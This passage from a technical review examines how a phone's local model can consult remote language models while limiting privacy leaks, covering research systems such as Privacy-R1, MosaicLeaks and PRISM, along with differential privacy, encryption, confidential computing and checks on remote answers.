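3. It asks a new question with the same answer: where does the user's cousin live?

The original question is therefore always available as one that leaks nothing. The local model only has to remove what the language model added, and since the answer must stay the same, the additions can't contain anything needed to answer the question. The test shows that a small model can learn to find the impersonal question inside a personal one, which would help the tenant. It can't cover cases where the private fact affects the answer, as the patient's HIV drug does.

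The definition of a leak also favours the method. The language model that judged the requests was instructed that asking for an objective fact is never a leak. Whether two drugs are safe together is an objective fact, so the patient's question would probably not count as a leak even if it named his drug. Three people checked 200 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 98.5% of them, but they were also looking for statements about the user.

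In *Privacy-R1*, from October 2025, protecting privacy did make the answers worse. This system splits a request into sentences and sends each one, unchanged, to either the local or the remote model. The local model then combines the results. A small network makes the choice for each sentence after reading all of them. It first learns to imitate a cautious rule that keeps any sentence with a private detail on the device. Then it learns by trial, with the reward

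R = (1 if the answer is at least as good as the remote model's, otherwise 0) − λ × leakage²

The weight λ is normally 5. In the tenant's case, sending two of her five private details gives a leakage of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.8, so a good letter would still earn 0.2, more than a poor letter with no leak. Sending three gives a penalty of 1.8, which is more than the reward for even the best letter. The network can so learn to reveal some details when they seem necessary for a good answer.

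The researchers tested it on medical conversations to which GPT-5 had added names, clinics, dates and record numbers. The local model, Qwen2-7B, scored 60.1% by itself.

| λ | Answers of at least equal quality | Private items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 79.2% | 1.2% |

Cutting leakage from 15.5% to 1.2% lowered quality by almost 11 points, even though most of the inserted details can't have mattered medically. This is probably because *Privacy-R1* can't reword anything. If a sentence gives both a symptom and the name of a clinic, the network has to send both or neither. The models that Zeng and colleagues trained could write a new question. So protecting privacy may barely reduce quality when the private details are unnecessary and the local model can remove them without losing useful information, but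 it reduces quality much more when either condition fails.

On PUPA, the set of real chatbot requests used in PAPILLON, the system in *Privacy-R1* scored 86.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and leaked 4.5% of private items, slightly better than PAPILLON on both counts. *Privacy-R1* lists the local model alone at 71.8%, but Li and colleagues, who built PUPA, reported 81.5% for that model alone and 71.8% for PAPILLON with its first instructions. The 41.2% that *Privacy-R1* lists for a one-billion-parameter model alone also matches the result for PAPILLON with its first instructions, which suggests that someone copied the wrong numbers. Measured against 81.5%, the gain from asking the larger model is less than five points.

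The other concerns the squared penalty. With an ordinary penalty of λ × leakage, the network leaked more than 80% of the private items in 16.2% of requests, compared with 1.1% for the squared version. The researchers say this is because squaring penalises large leaks more heavily. But leakage is never above 1, so its square is never larger than the leakage. If both versions used a λ of 5, the penalty for sending 80% of the items would have been 4 with the ordinary version and only 3.2 with the squared one. The difference in behaviour may be real, but the size of the penalty can't explain it.

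*PrivMeSA* provides better evidence that privacy can be protected with little loss of accuracy, because its anonymity score covers clinical facts that a specialist might well want, such as a patient's age and vital signs. In the shorter training run, accuracy was 50.2% with the privacy terms and 49.9% without them. With the terms, the typical number of patients who fitted the messages in one visit rose from 20 to 1,954. An age range or the word "fast" for a heart rate was apparently enough for these predictions, though a question about a drug dose might need the exact numbers.

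### Harmless questions that add up

*Privacy-R1* handles one request at a time, and most of the factual questions took a single exchange. In longer tasks, the details revealed in separate questions can also add up.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies this with research programs that read a company's private documents and also search the web. The observer sees only the searches, in order. In one example, a program looks for the growth in a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020. Its first two web searches name the chain and the topic but find nothing, because the figure, 15%, is in a private document. The next part of the task is about a public fact connected with that number, so the third search includes "15%". None of the searches states that the chain's online traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who reads them in order can guess it.

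The benchmark has 1,001 such chains of questions. A language model playing the observer tries to work out what the program is researching, answer specific questions about the private documents, and make true claims about the company without prompting. A chain counts as leaking if any answer or claim is at least partly right. The table shows results for one small model, Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Chains solved | Chains with a leak | Web searches per chain |
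|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for the task alone made the leaks much worse because the model learned to search more. Instructing the untrained model to protect privacy lowered the leak rate only to 25.5%, and most of that drop came from searching less. Training for privacy changed the searches themselves, reducing the share that named the company from 42.9% for the untrained model to 16.8%.

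The privacy reward works by finding the search that completes the picture. A small classifier estimates P, the chance that a set of searches leaks something. For each new batch of searches, the penalty is the larger of two amounts, and never less than zero:

P(new batch) − 0.5

P(recent searches with the new batch) − max(P(recent searches without it), 0.5)

Suppose the new batch scores 0.2 by itself and the earlier ones score 0.4, but all of them together score 0.9. The first amount is negative and the second is 0.4, so the new batch gets a penalty of 0.4 even though it looks harmless alone. The model can learn from this which step caused the problem, which it couldn't learn from a single penalty at the end of the task.

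The low leak rate depends on which model checks for leaks. On 100 of the chains, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, measured a leak rate of 14.3% for the privacy-trained model, compared with 7.3% for the usual observer. Gurung and colleagues designed the chains so that a program could solve them without leaking, so the small loss of accuracy has the same limitation as the PrivQA result.

Details from separate consultations can also combine to narrow down who a patient is. *PrivMeSA* measures this with a register of 205,504 emergency patients. An attacker model extracts the facts from everything sent during a visit, and a program counts how many patients in the register match them. For linked visits, it counts only the patients who match the facts from every visit. The table shows how often ten or fewer patients matched, with Gemma 4 12B as the local model.

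| System | After one visit | After linking a patient's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with privacy instructions | 48% | 92% |
| PAPILLON | 1% | 8% |
| *PrivMeSA* | 0% | 0% |

PAPILLON removed enough from each message to protect nearly every visit when considered alone, but a patient who came back several times was easier to find. The test covered 100 patients with three to ten visits each and assumed an attacker who could search the hospital's own register, which few operators could do.

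Rewarding anonymity over linked visits worked less well than rewarding it over single visits. In a smaller version of the experiment, the linked reward left 96% of patients identifiable to within a group of ten or fewer, compared with 61% for the single-visit reward. The untrained model revealed so much that the details from linked visits usually matched only one patient. Revealing less in one visit didn't change the reward, because the other visits still identified the patient. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same case, and it can't learn when they all score the same. Single-visit scores did differ between attempts, and each improvement also protected the linked record.

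Other studies suggest that models leak less new information in later turns than in early ones. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed conversations between AI agents for up to 20 steps and found that more than 60% of first-time disclosures came between the first step and the third, with later steps adding little. *Loose Lips* (2026) found a similar pattern in six-turn conversations, where the rate of leaks was highest in the first turn or two and then fell for almost every model. Even so, the distinct information leaked by the sixth turn totaled up to three times what typically leaked in the first.

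These results count the private facts an agent disclosed but don't measure what a reader could infer by combining them. A late disclosure can be rare and still do the most damage, as the last detail did for the man who asked about sick pay. To stop at the right moment, a system therefore needs a running record of what it has already revealed. *CAMP* (2026) keeps one for each conversation and intervenes when the combination becomes risky. In four invented conversations, it sent no real personal details to the outside model, while Presidio, which checked each turn separately, let through three to six types of detail. Four conversations are too few to show how often CAMP would fail.

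### What the act of asking reveals

Follow-up questions reveal why the first answer was not enough. If the patient's phone asks about his two drugs, is told they are safe together at normal doses, and then asks about people with poor kidney function, the operator can guess that he has this condition. In code repair, a second question usually describes an error, which shows that the company tried the suggested change and what happened when it did.

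A follow-up question can also rest on a wrong guess. In one case from Zeng and colleagues, the local model asked who directed the 2005 film *Runaway*, and the remote model replied that it needed more context. The local model guessed a director, based its next question on the guess, and got a wrong final answer. The remote model could not detect the mistake. A wrong guess in a question might even protect privacy by misleading an observer, but the user may then get a wrong answer.

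Even an unreadable question can reveal something if the device asks more often about some subjects than others. Suppose a phone consults a larger model on 60% of medical requests and 5% of other requests, and one request in ten is medical. Someone who sees only that the phone has sent a question can calculate

chance that it is medical = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 57%

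The chance was 10% before the phone asked, and it would stay at 10% if the phone consulted on every request, because the observer would learn nothing from the fact that it asked. So a model that learns to ask only when it needs help discloses less text overall, but each question reveals more about the kind of request behind it.

The timing and recipient of a message can also reveal private information. In *PrivMeSA*, one specialist interprets test results, so a message to it suggests that results have arrived. Another predicts whether the patient will go home, so a message to it suggests that the visit is nearly over.

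The training rewards in these studies do not account for this kind of information. Zeng and colleagues penalise unnecessary questions for efficiency, and *PrivMeSA* scores not asking roughly the same as asking carefully. The observer in *MosaicLeaks* tries to infer the purpose of the research from the order of the searches, and Wang and colleagues had their attacker guess the task from the whole transcript, but both observers could read the text. The study of how RouteLLM handled medical requests gives the clearest measurement of what the choice of model reveals without the text.

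A phone could hide the timing of its questions by sending them on a fixed schedule, with decoys when it has nothing to ask, but that would cost money and delay urgent answers. The phone could also send fewer questions. *PrivMeSA* turns each finished consultation into a general lesson, stores it on the hospital's own machines, and checks these lessons before it sends anything new. Starting with no lessons, it cut the average number of messages per visit from 7.02 to 5.98 over 897 visits, with no loss of accuracy. By the last quarter of the visits, stored lessons answered about a fifth of the questions that the local model drafted. One person's phone would build up useful lessons much more slowly, because it would see fewer similar cases than a hospital does.

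## Noise, encryption and protected hardware

A measured leak rate applies only to the attacker used in the test. In *MosaicLeaks*, the privacy-trained model's leak rate roughly doubled when a stronger model read the same searches. PriCon's 0% also comes from a single attacker, and nobody can test a disguise against future models. Random noise, encryption and protected hardware can offer explicit guarantees that hold against any reader, as long as certain assumptions are true.

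### Noise with a stated limit

*Local differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from a message by making it partly random before it leaves the device. Let M be the random procedure that turns a private value x into the value y that the device sends. M satisfies the definition with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two possible private values x and x′ and any y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

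The parameter ε limits how much more likely a message can be under one private value than under another. At ε = 0 the message reveals nothing, and a larger ε allows it to reveal more.

Suppose a survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and each person tells the truth with 75% probability and gives the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. That makes e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If a reader initially thought there was a 10% chance that a particular person's true answer was yes, the odds were 1 to 9. Seeing a "yes" raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. That one reply can't multiply the odds by more than three, however much computing power or background knowledge the reader has.

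The survey still works because the noise cancels out over many people. If the true answer is yes for 30% of them, about 40% will say yes (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25), and the researchers can work back from 40% to 30%.

A single question to a remote model has no crowd to average over. With K possible values, the standard method sends the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise sends one of the others at random. If the patient's HIV drug is one of 300 possible drugs and ε is ln 3, then p = 3 / 302, or 1%. In 99 cases out of 100, the remote model would answer a question about the wrong drug. Raising p to 75% takes an ε of 6.8, which lets a reader's odds rise by a factor of 897.

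Repeating the question weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the phone asks five times with fresh noise and ε = ln 3 each time, a reader's odds can rise by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. The phone can avoid this by storing the first noisy version and sending it again.

### PRISM

Noise does less damage if the device adds it only where there is something to hide. Zhan, Shen and colleagues, in *PRISM*, a system presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, do this in four stages:

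1. The device finds names, places, dates and similar details with Presidio. Each type of detail has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to a risk score. If the request contains a person's name or a word such as "I", the device marks every detail for protection. It would mark Tokyo in a user's holiday plans but not in a question about which country Tokyo is in.
2. A small trained component uses the score and the marks to choose between the cloud model, the local model and a combination of the two.
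3. For the combination, the device adds noise to each marked detail, first to its type and then to its value.
4. The cloud model writes a sketch of an answer from the noisy request. The local model then writes the full answer from the sketch and the original request.

In the paper's examples, a maths problem goes straight to the cloud, a request for a holiday plan uses both models, and a question from someone with bipolar disorder stays on the device. The patient's question would probably stay there too, so the phone would have to answer it without the help it needs from the larger model.

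The third stage divides ε between the type and the value of a detail:

ε_type = ε × w / (w + (1 − w) × α), and ε_value = ε − ε_type

Here w is the weight for that type of detail and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If a name has a weight of 0.8, the total ε is 2 and α is 0.5, the formula assigns 1.78 of the ε to the type and 0.22 to the value. With three possible types and three possible values, the device keeps the type 75% of the time. When it does, it keeps the actual name 38% of the time, barely more than the 33% of a random pick. Zhan and colleagues describe the larger share as stronger protection for the type, but a larger ε means less noise, so the type is protected less. This may still be sensible, since people usually want to hide a name rather than the fact that they mentioned one.

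Noise can garble the details of a request. In one example, a user wants help with a six-day trip to New York in August with a friend called Alice, for 3,481 euros. In the noisy version, the user is going to Bibury Town in 2006 with "my friend Monday" on "a fever, Mike trip". A remote model can still recognize this as a request for a travel plan, but the local model has to supply nearly all the specific details.

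Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 requests about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The local models ran on a laptop with a graphics card, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Quality | Time | Energy used by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, original request | 8.14 | 5.1 s | 296 J |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 s | 687 J |
| Noise on recognised details only | 5.94 | 21.2 s | 1,771 J |
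| Noise on every word | 5.72 | 20.6 s | 1,708 J |
| Local model alone | 5.09 | 17.8 s | 1,574 J |

PRISM did better than the other noise methods on all three measures, but much of its advantage may come from avoiding noise. A quarter of the requests were general-knowledge questions with no private content, which PRISM could send to the cloud unchanged, while the other two methods put every request through noise and local rewriting. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many requests took each route, so the quality of the answers to noisy requests can't be worked out from the averages. Quality also stayed fairly stable as ε went from 0.01 to 100. With three options, the device keeps the true value about a third of the time at 0.01 and practically always at 100. If that made little difference to the answers, the remote model probably contributed little that depended on those details.

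PRISM's evaluation included no attacks, so the case for its privacy rests on the mathematical guarantee. That guarantee applies to each marked detail separately, so a request with five marked details and an ε of 2 for each has a total ε of 10. It doesn't cover the rest of the request's wording, details that Presidio misses, or any request that goes straight to the cloud.

### Computing on encrypted data

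Encryption could protect the whole question without changing its meaning. Ordinary encryption protects a message only on its way to the server, which has to decrypt it before a model can use it. With *homomorphic encryption*, the server computes on the question while it is still encrypted and returns an encrypted result that only the user's device can decrypt.

A toy example shows how a server can multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The device encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. The server multiplies 8 by 31 to get 248, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 17. The device decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after division by 33, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4. Anyone could break a code this small, but real schemes use the same idea with enormous numbers.

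A language model performs billions of multiplications and additions for every token, along with other functions that an encrypted system usually has to approximate. Each encrypted number is also much larger than the original and much slower to work with. If encryption made a model 1,000 times slower (an invented figure), one that normally writes 50 tokens a second would take 20 seconds per token, and a 200-token answer would take more than an hour.

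Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *As We May Search*, consider encrypted computing still too computationally demanding even for interactive document search, which is usually a lighter job than running a large model. Apple and Google, the companies with the most to gain from encrypted computing, have chosen protected hardware for their assistants instead. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's cloud system in 2024, explains that a large model needs unencrypted access to the request. Apple added more protected hardware when it expanded the system in 2026, and Google adopted protected hardware in 2025.

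Encryption is already practical for simpler jobs. In *private information retrieval*, a device fetches an entry from a database without revealing which one. In one method, the device sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the wanted entry and a 0 for every other. The server multiplies each entry by its encrypted number and adds up the results, so only the wanted entry remains. The server has to process the whole database, because skipping an entry would reveal that the user didn't want it. Apple uses private retrieval to find ready-made emoji and images that match a user's words, and says in its September 2026 privacy notice that it learns neither the query nor the result.

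This could suit the patient better than any of the rewriting methods. A server could hold an entry for each of the 44,850 possible pairs of 300 drugs. His phone would fetch the entry for his pair, and the operator would learn only that someone had consulted a table of drug interactions. But a lookup can return only existing entries. If the answer also depends on his kidney disease, either the table must cover it or the phone must work out how it changes the answer.

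### Protected hardware

*Confidential computing* lets the model read the question but is designed to stop anyone else from reading it. The server's processor runs the model in an isolated area, called a *trusted execution environment*, and encrypts that area's memory so that administrators and other programs on the same machine can't read it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes this as encrypting data while it is in use, as well as in storage and in transit.

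Before sending anything, a phone must also verify that it is connected to such a machine. It does this through *attestation*, a signed proof of which software the server is running. The server's hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the software can't copy. The phone checks the signature and sends the question only if the fingerprint matches that of approved software.

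Apple's system uses the company's own chips and server software. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone contacts the service through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. A token shows that the phone may use the service without naming its owner.
2. The service offers a small group of servers. It doesn't know whose phone is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person to a compromised machine.
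3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its software fingerprint with a public log that Apple can add to but can't secretly alter.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple promises that even its own staff can't see the data during this process. It left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server and examine it, and it publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called the design far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that the promise not to keep data could hold only if Apple didn't use the system for training. Apple later said, in an account of its models, that it doesn't train them on users' private data.

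In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the protected area. For the most sensitive components, the proof of which software is running depends on at least two separate suppliers, so a single dishonest or compromised supplier shouldn't be able to fake it. Not all the protections were in place at the start, and Apple planned to phase in the rest over the summer.

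Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, and Yagnik promised that "not even Google" could access the data. The system combines protected AMD processors with Google's own AI chips, and other companies run the relays that hide users' addresses. Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), shows that outsiders could check less of this system than of Apple's. Google published fingerprints of the software but checked its servers' proofs against internal values. It promised to let outside experts inspect those proofs in a later release.

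The brief also states that the system discards a user's data at the end of each session. In September 2026, Trail of Bits listed an audit of "Secure Server-Side Memory" for the same system, so this may not be true of every later feature.

### How the devices choose

Neither company has published an exact rule for when a device uses the cloud. Apple says its system analyses whether the device can handle a request, may use the cloud for more complex ones, and sends only the relevant data. Its on-device models have 3 billion parameters or, on the most capable devices, 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time. Apple says its strongest cloud model handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software.

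The consultancy Thoughtworks gives a more detailed account, which Apple's documents don't confirm. It describes a component that checks the device's battery and temperature, the length of the text, the amount of reasoning needed and how quickly the user needs a reply. Thoughtworks also mentions exceptions for privacy, such as keeping crash detection and heart-rhythm checks on the device.

Outside tests give firmer evidence for an earlier version. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) monitored the programs on a Mac that pass requests to the cloud. The Mac proofread text and changed its tone on the device, but used the cloud to summarise text, list its key points or draft a reply to an email. It made this choice without telling the user, and it had no setting for using only local models. Users can switch on a report of these requests, but it lists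 them only after the device has sent them.

In these tests, the choice between device and cloud depended on the type of task. A request to summarize a hospital letter would go to the cloud just like a request to summarize a recipe, while a request to make the tenant's letter more polite would stay on the device. As in a cascade, the choice depends on what the small model can handle, and whether the content is worth disclosing plays no part. Apple's position is that its cloud is private enough for disclosure not to matter.

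Google's brief also doesn't explain how a phone decides when to use the cloud. Its first two examples were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries of recordings in more languages. 9to5Google reported that Magic Cue still uses the small model on the phone too, and that users who turn on developer options can see calls to the cloud in a network log. Private AI Compute's protections may not cover everything a user asks. Jacobs reports in *Apple's on-device AI dream is running into the hard limits* that Google handles full Gemini conversations in the cloud, but neither that report nor Google's brief says those conversations run in Private AI Compute.

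### Whether anything still needs withholding

If only the model can read a question, and the server then deletes it, there seems to be no reason to hide anything. The patient could send his whole medical record and get the best answer available. Protected hardware would therefore avoid the worse answers that came from hiding details in the medical questions tested by Huang and colleagues. It would also partly meet the objection from contextual integrity, because it would enforce a condition on how the recipient can use the information.

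The argument is strong, but it assumes that the protection works, and the user now has to trust different parties for that. The chip makers must have built the isolation correctly and kept their signing keys safe. The software must delete the data it is supposed to delete, since the model works on the unencrypted question and encryption cannot ensure deletion. Attestation proves only which program is running, so a server with a serious bug can still produce a valid proof.

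Outside researchers also face limits when inspecting Apple's "verifiable" server software. Apple publishes the software as finished programs, with source code for only some of them, and Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers can't rebuild those programs from source to check that the two match. Apple can also wait up to 90 days after logging a new version to publish it, so a phone may trust a version that no outsider has been able to examine. The log makes it hard for Apple to hide a bad version forever, which deters Apple from using one but doesn't prevent it.

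Dittmar and colleagues found several differences between Apple's documents and the running system. Apple designed its access tokens for one use each, but the same token worked two to five times. The servers also skipped a signature check that exists in the published source code. The most important finding for a phone that asks several questions is that each token contains a value that can link it to a longer-lasting token on the same device. Only the server that handles the request should receive everything needed to make the link, and it still wouldn't learn the owner's name. But a compromised server could tell which of the requests it received came from the same device, and questions that are harmless separately can reveal private information together.

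Someone outside the protected area may also learn from side channels, such as the timing or size of messages. In *SNPeek*, Moghimi, Zhang and colleagues study such leaks from privacy software on confidential machines and treat the company that hosts the machine as a possible attacker. The auditors at NCC Group (2025) found timing differences in the relay of Google's system that might be used to identify users, and they reported that their coverage of several components, including the relay, was limited. A busy relay mixes traffic from many people, which should make such an attack harder. Apple's privacy notice allows the company to collect the approximate size of a request and its reply, the feature used and the time taken, but not linked to the user's account.

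The joint rule can take these doubts into account by multiplying the leakage by the chance f that the protection fails. In the earlier example, at a price of 3, the phone did best to answer alone. With protected hardware, the scores become

full question: 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.02 − 3f = 0.33 − 3f

redacted question: 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.02 − 0.6f = 0.23 − 0.6f

If f is 2%, the full question scores 0.27 and the redacted one 0.22, so the phone should send everything. If f is 10%, the scores are 0.03 and 0.17, so redacting is better. The scores are equal when f is about 4%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of f, and it may change suddenly if someone finds a flaw in a widely used chip. A failure could also expose many people at once.

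Protected hardware could therefore change the decision for the patient, because he can't get a good answer without naming his drug. Even with it, the tenant has no reason to send her landlord's name or her address. She loses almost nothing by leaving them out, so even a very small f is a reason to do so.

The protection also ends when information leaves the protected servers. Apple's assistant can search the web for current information, and its privacy notice refers users to a separate document for how Search handles their data. A cloud model that has read the patient's whole record could include his drug and his kidney disease in a search. Attestation may help show whether the operator is running the model it promised, but the phone still has to decide whether a question needs that model.

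## How reliable the answer is and how it can be checked

Attestation can show that the operator runs the model it promised, but the user can still get a wrong answer even if nobody means to mislead him. The remote model may be wrong. It may answer the rewritten question correctly, but that question may lack a detail that changes the answer. Or the local model may misapply a correct reply.

The answer to the patient's question can be wrong in all three ways. The remote model might confuse his HIV drug with a similar one. It might correctly reply that the two drugs are safe together at normal doses, when the local model hasn't mentioned his kidney disease, which makes a normal dose too high for him. Or it might advise taking the drugs four hours apart, and the local model might put them at the same hour in his daily schedule.

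These risks compound. Suppose the remote model answers the rewritten question correctly 95% of the time, its correct answers fit the original question 90% of the time, and the local model applies a fitting answer correctly 90% of the time. All three steps succeed in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of cases. The local steps matter as much to reliability as the remote one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found in their financial experiment that the local side caused slightly more of the wrong answers they examined than the remote model did.

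### How much weight a reply deserves

Take a yes-or-no question that the local model gets right 60% of the time and the remote model 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| Local model | Remote model | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

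The models disagree 42% of the time, and the remote model is right in 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% of those cases. When they agree, the shared answer is right 0.54 / 0.58 = 93% of the time.

Suppose the local model leaves out a private detail that reverses the right answer for one user in four. The remote model still answers the rewritten question correctly 90% of the time, but its reply is right for the user only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. When the two models disagree, the remote model is then right 61% of the time, and when they agree, their answer is right 78% of the time. The local model should therefore defer less when it leaves more out of the question. If the remote model's accuracy for the user fell to 60%, the two models would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed.

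The 70% is an average over all users. The reply is still right 90% of the time for three users in four, but only 10% of the time for the rest. The phone has more specific information about its owner than this average provides. If it keeps a list of what it removed and checks whether each item could change the answer, it can judge a reply's reliability better than a phone that discounts every reply equally.

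The local model's confidence also varies from one question to the next. If it is 95% sure of an answer, and that figure is well calibrated, it should keep the answer even when a remote model with 90% accuracy disagrees, because it will be right in 68% of such disagreements. However, small models are often overconfident, so this exception should apply only when the local model's confidence scores have matched its accuracy on similar questions.

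The calculation so far assumes that the local model uses the reply sensibly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, drop that assumption. Let G be the local model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a right reply, and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. If the remote model is right with probability r, accuracy after asking is rP⁺ + (1 − r)P⁻. When right replies help more than wrong ones, asking improves accuracy only if

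r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

Suppose the local model answers correctly 90% of the time after a right reply from the remote model and 10% of the time after a wrong one. If the local model is right 60% of the time alone, consulting improves its accuracy only when the remote model is right more than 62.5% of the time. If the local model is right 85% of the time alone, that threshold rises to about 94%.

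Kawada and Kellis tested how wrong answers affect a model's accuracy on arithmetic by showing models wrong answers that were close to the right one. These raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that a model almost never solved, but cut it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems that it usually solved. So a phone's model that consults a larger one on questions it could have answered alone risks becoming less accurate as well as exposing the phone owner's private data.

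### When both models make the same mistake

Language models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

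Agreement is less reassuring when models tend to pick the same wrong option. On questions with four options, the same two models as before are both wrong 4% of the time. If they picked wrong options at random in those cases, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 2.4% of the time. If they picked the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it would be wrong 4.3% of the time.

Both models can also fail on the same hard questions, which makes them wrong together more often than independence predicts. If both are wrong on 8% of the yes-or-no questions instead of 4%, with the local model still 60% accurate and the remote model 90%, an answer they agree on is right 88% of the time instead of 93%. But when they disagree, the remote model is right 94% of the time instead of 86%, because most of its mistakes are now on questions the local model also gets wrong. Shared errors therefore justify trusting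 agreement less and, on questions like these, deferring more to the remote model when the two disagree.

The local model is also poor at catching mistakes it tends to make. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then presented it as a suggestion. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, accepted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time but comparable wrong answers only 6.4%.

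Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and 6.6 points more often in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If a phone consults two leading models from different companies, their answers are therefore likely to be less independent than a user might expect.

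### Checks open to a weaker model

A local model can sometimes recognise a bad answer even when it couldn't have produced a better one. If the reply is a program, the device can run it on invented cases with known answers without revealing anything to the operator. In the earlier chart example, the program always calculated the second of two annual increases instead of the larger one. Testing it on one invented series with a larger first increase would expose the mistake.

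If the reply is a solution, the device can test it against the original conditions, as Wang and colleagues' PriCon does. In the hospital example, where the hospitals get 6, 2 and 2 units, the local model can easily confirm that the shares add up to ten and that no hospital gets more than it needs. Confirming that no other division does less harm takes more work. Because harm in this example grows with the square of each hospital's shortage, the model only has to check that moving one unit from any hospital to another increases the total harm, which takes six comparisons.

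Only the local side can also check the reply against the private facts. The tenant's phone can compare the proposed instalments with her reduced wages. The patient's phone can check whether the reply still holds for someone with kidney disease, but a weak model may lack the knowledge to do this. The phone could instead include in its first question a request for the conditions that would change the answer, so that the reply might cover kidney disease without the question mentioning it.

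Asking the same model again in different words is less useful. A model can repeat a mistake consistently, as the one-billion-parameter Gemma model did when it answered the same questions several times. A reworded question that still leaves out something important will probably get the same unsuitable answer. New wording may also reveal details that the first version hid, and the operator can compare the two.

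A second provider can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it may help less than expected. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the local model and the first remote model agree, a contrary reply from the second provider shouldn't change the answer, so there is no reason to ask. If they disagree, using the second provider's answer raises the chance of being right from 86% to 90%. For a question with a leakage of 0.2, that gain of about 0.043 justifies the extra disclosure only if the weight the user gives to a unit of leakage is below about 0.21. Shared errors reduce the gain, and a second provider that gets the same rewritten question also lacks whatever the local model left out.

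Models often pay for checks that can't help. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios involving unreliable partners, whom the models could rely on, help or pay to test. The rules specified every cost and probability, so the best choice was always known. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in 56.5%.

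One group of 74 scenarios included 32 in which testing a partner wasn't worth the fee. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of those 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 needless tests. For 61 of them, no result could have improved a later decision, so the test would have been useless even if it were free. In delegation, a check can disclose more private data, so the same habit would reduce privacy. Chu and Huang also found models skipping tests that were worth buying, so a general instruction to check less wouldn't solve the problem.

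### Which tasks are easier to check than to solve

Some tasks have a quick test that catches every wrong answer. Others have one that catches only some, or none at all. Kawada and Kellis classify the tasks in their experiments this way:

| Task | Quick check | Wrong answers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | Put the values back in | None, if there is only one solution |
| True-or-false values that must meet a list of conditions | Test every condition | None |
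| Sums and products | Compare the last digit | Those with the right last digit |
| Physics problems | Check the sign and conservation laws | Those with the right sign |
| Word problems | Check that the size is plausible | Those of a plausible size |

For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. The last digit of 8 × 4 + 5 is 7, so checking the last digit rules out 138 but not 137. To rule out 137, the local model has to do the full calculation.

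The tenant can check her letter by reading it, since she knows the facts and can judge the tone. The patient's question is much harder to check, because his phone can't work out from his private facts whether two drugs interact. If the reply says that they do, the phone might be able to confirm it in a trusted reference. To confirm that they are safe together, it would need a reference complete enough that a missing warning is evidence of safety.

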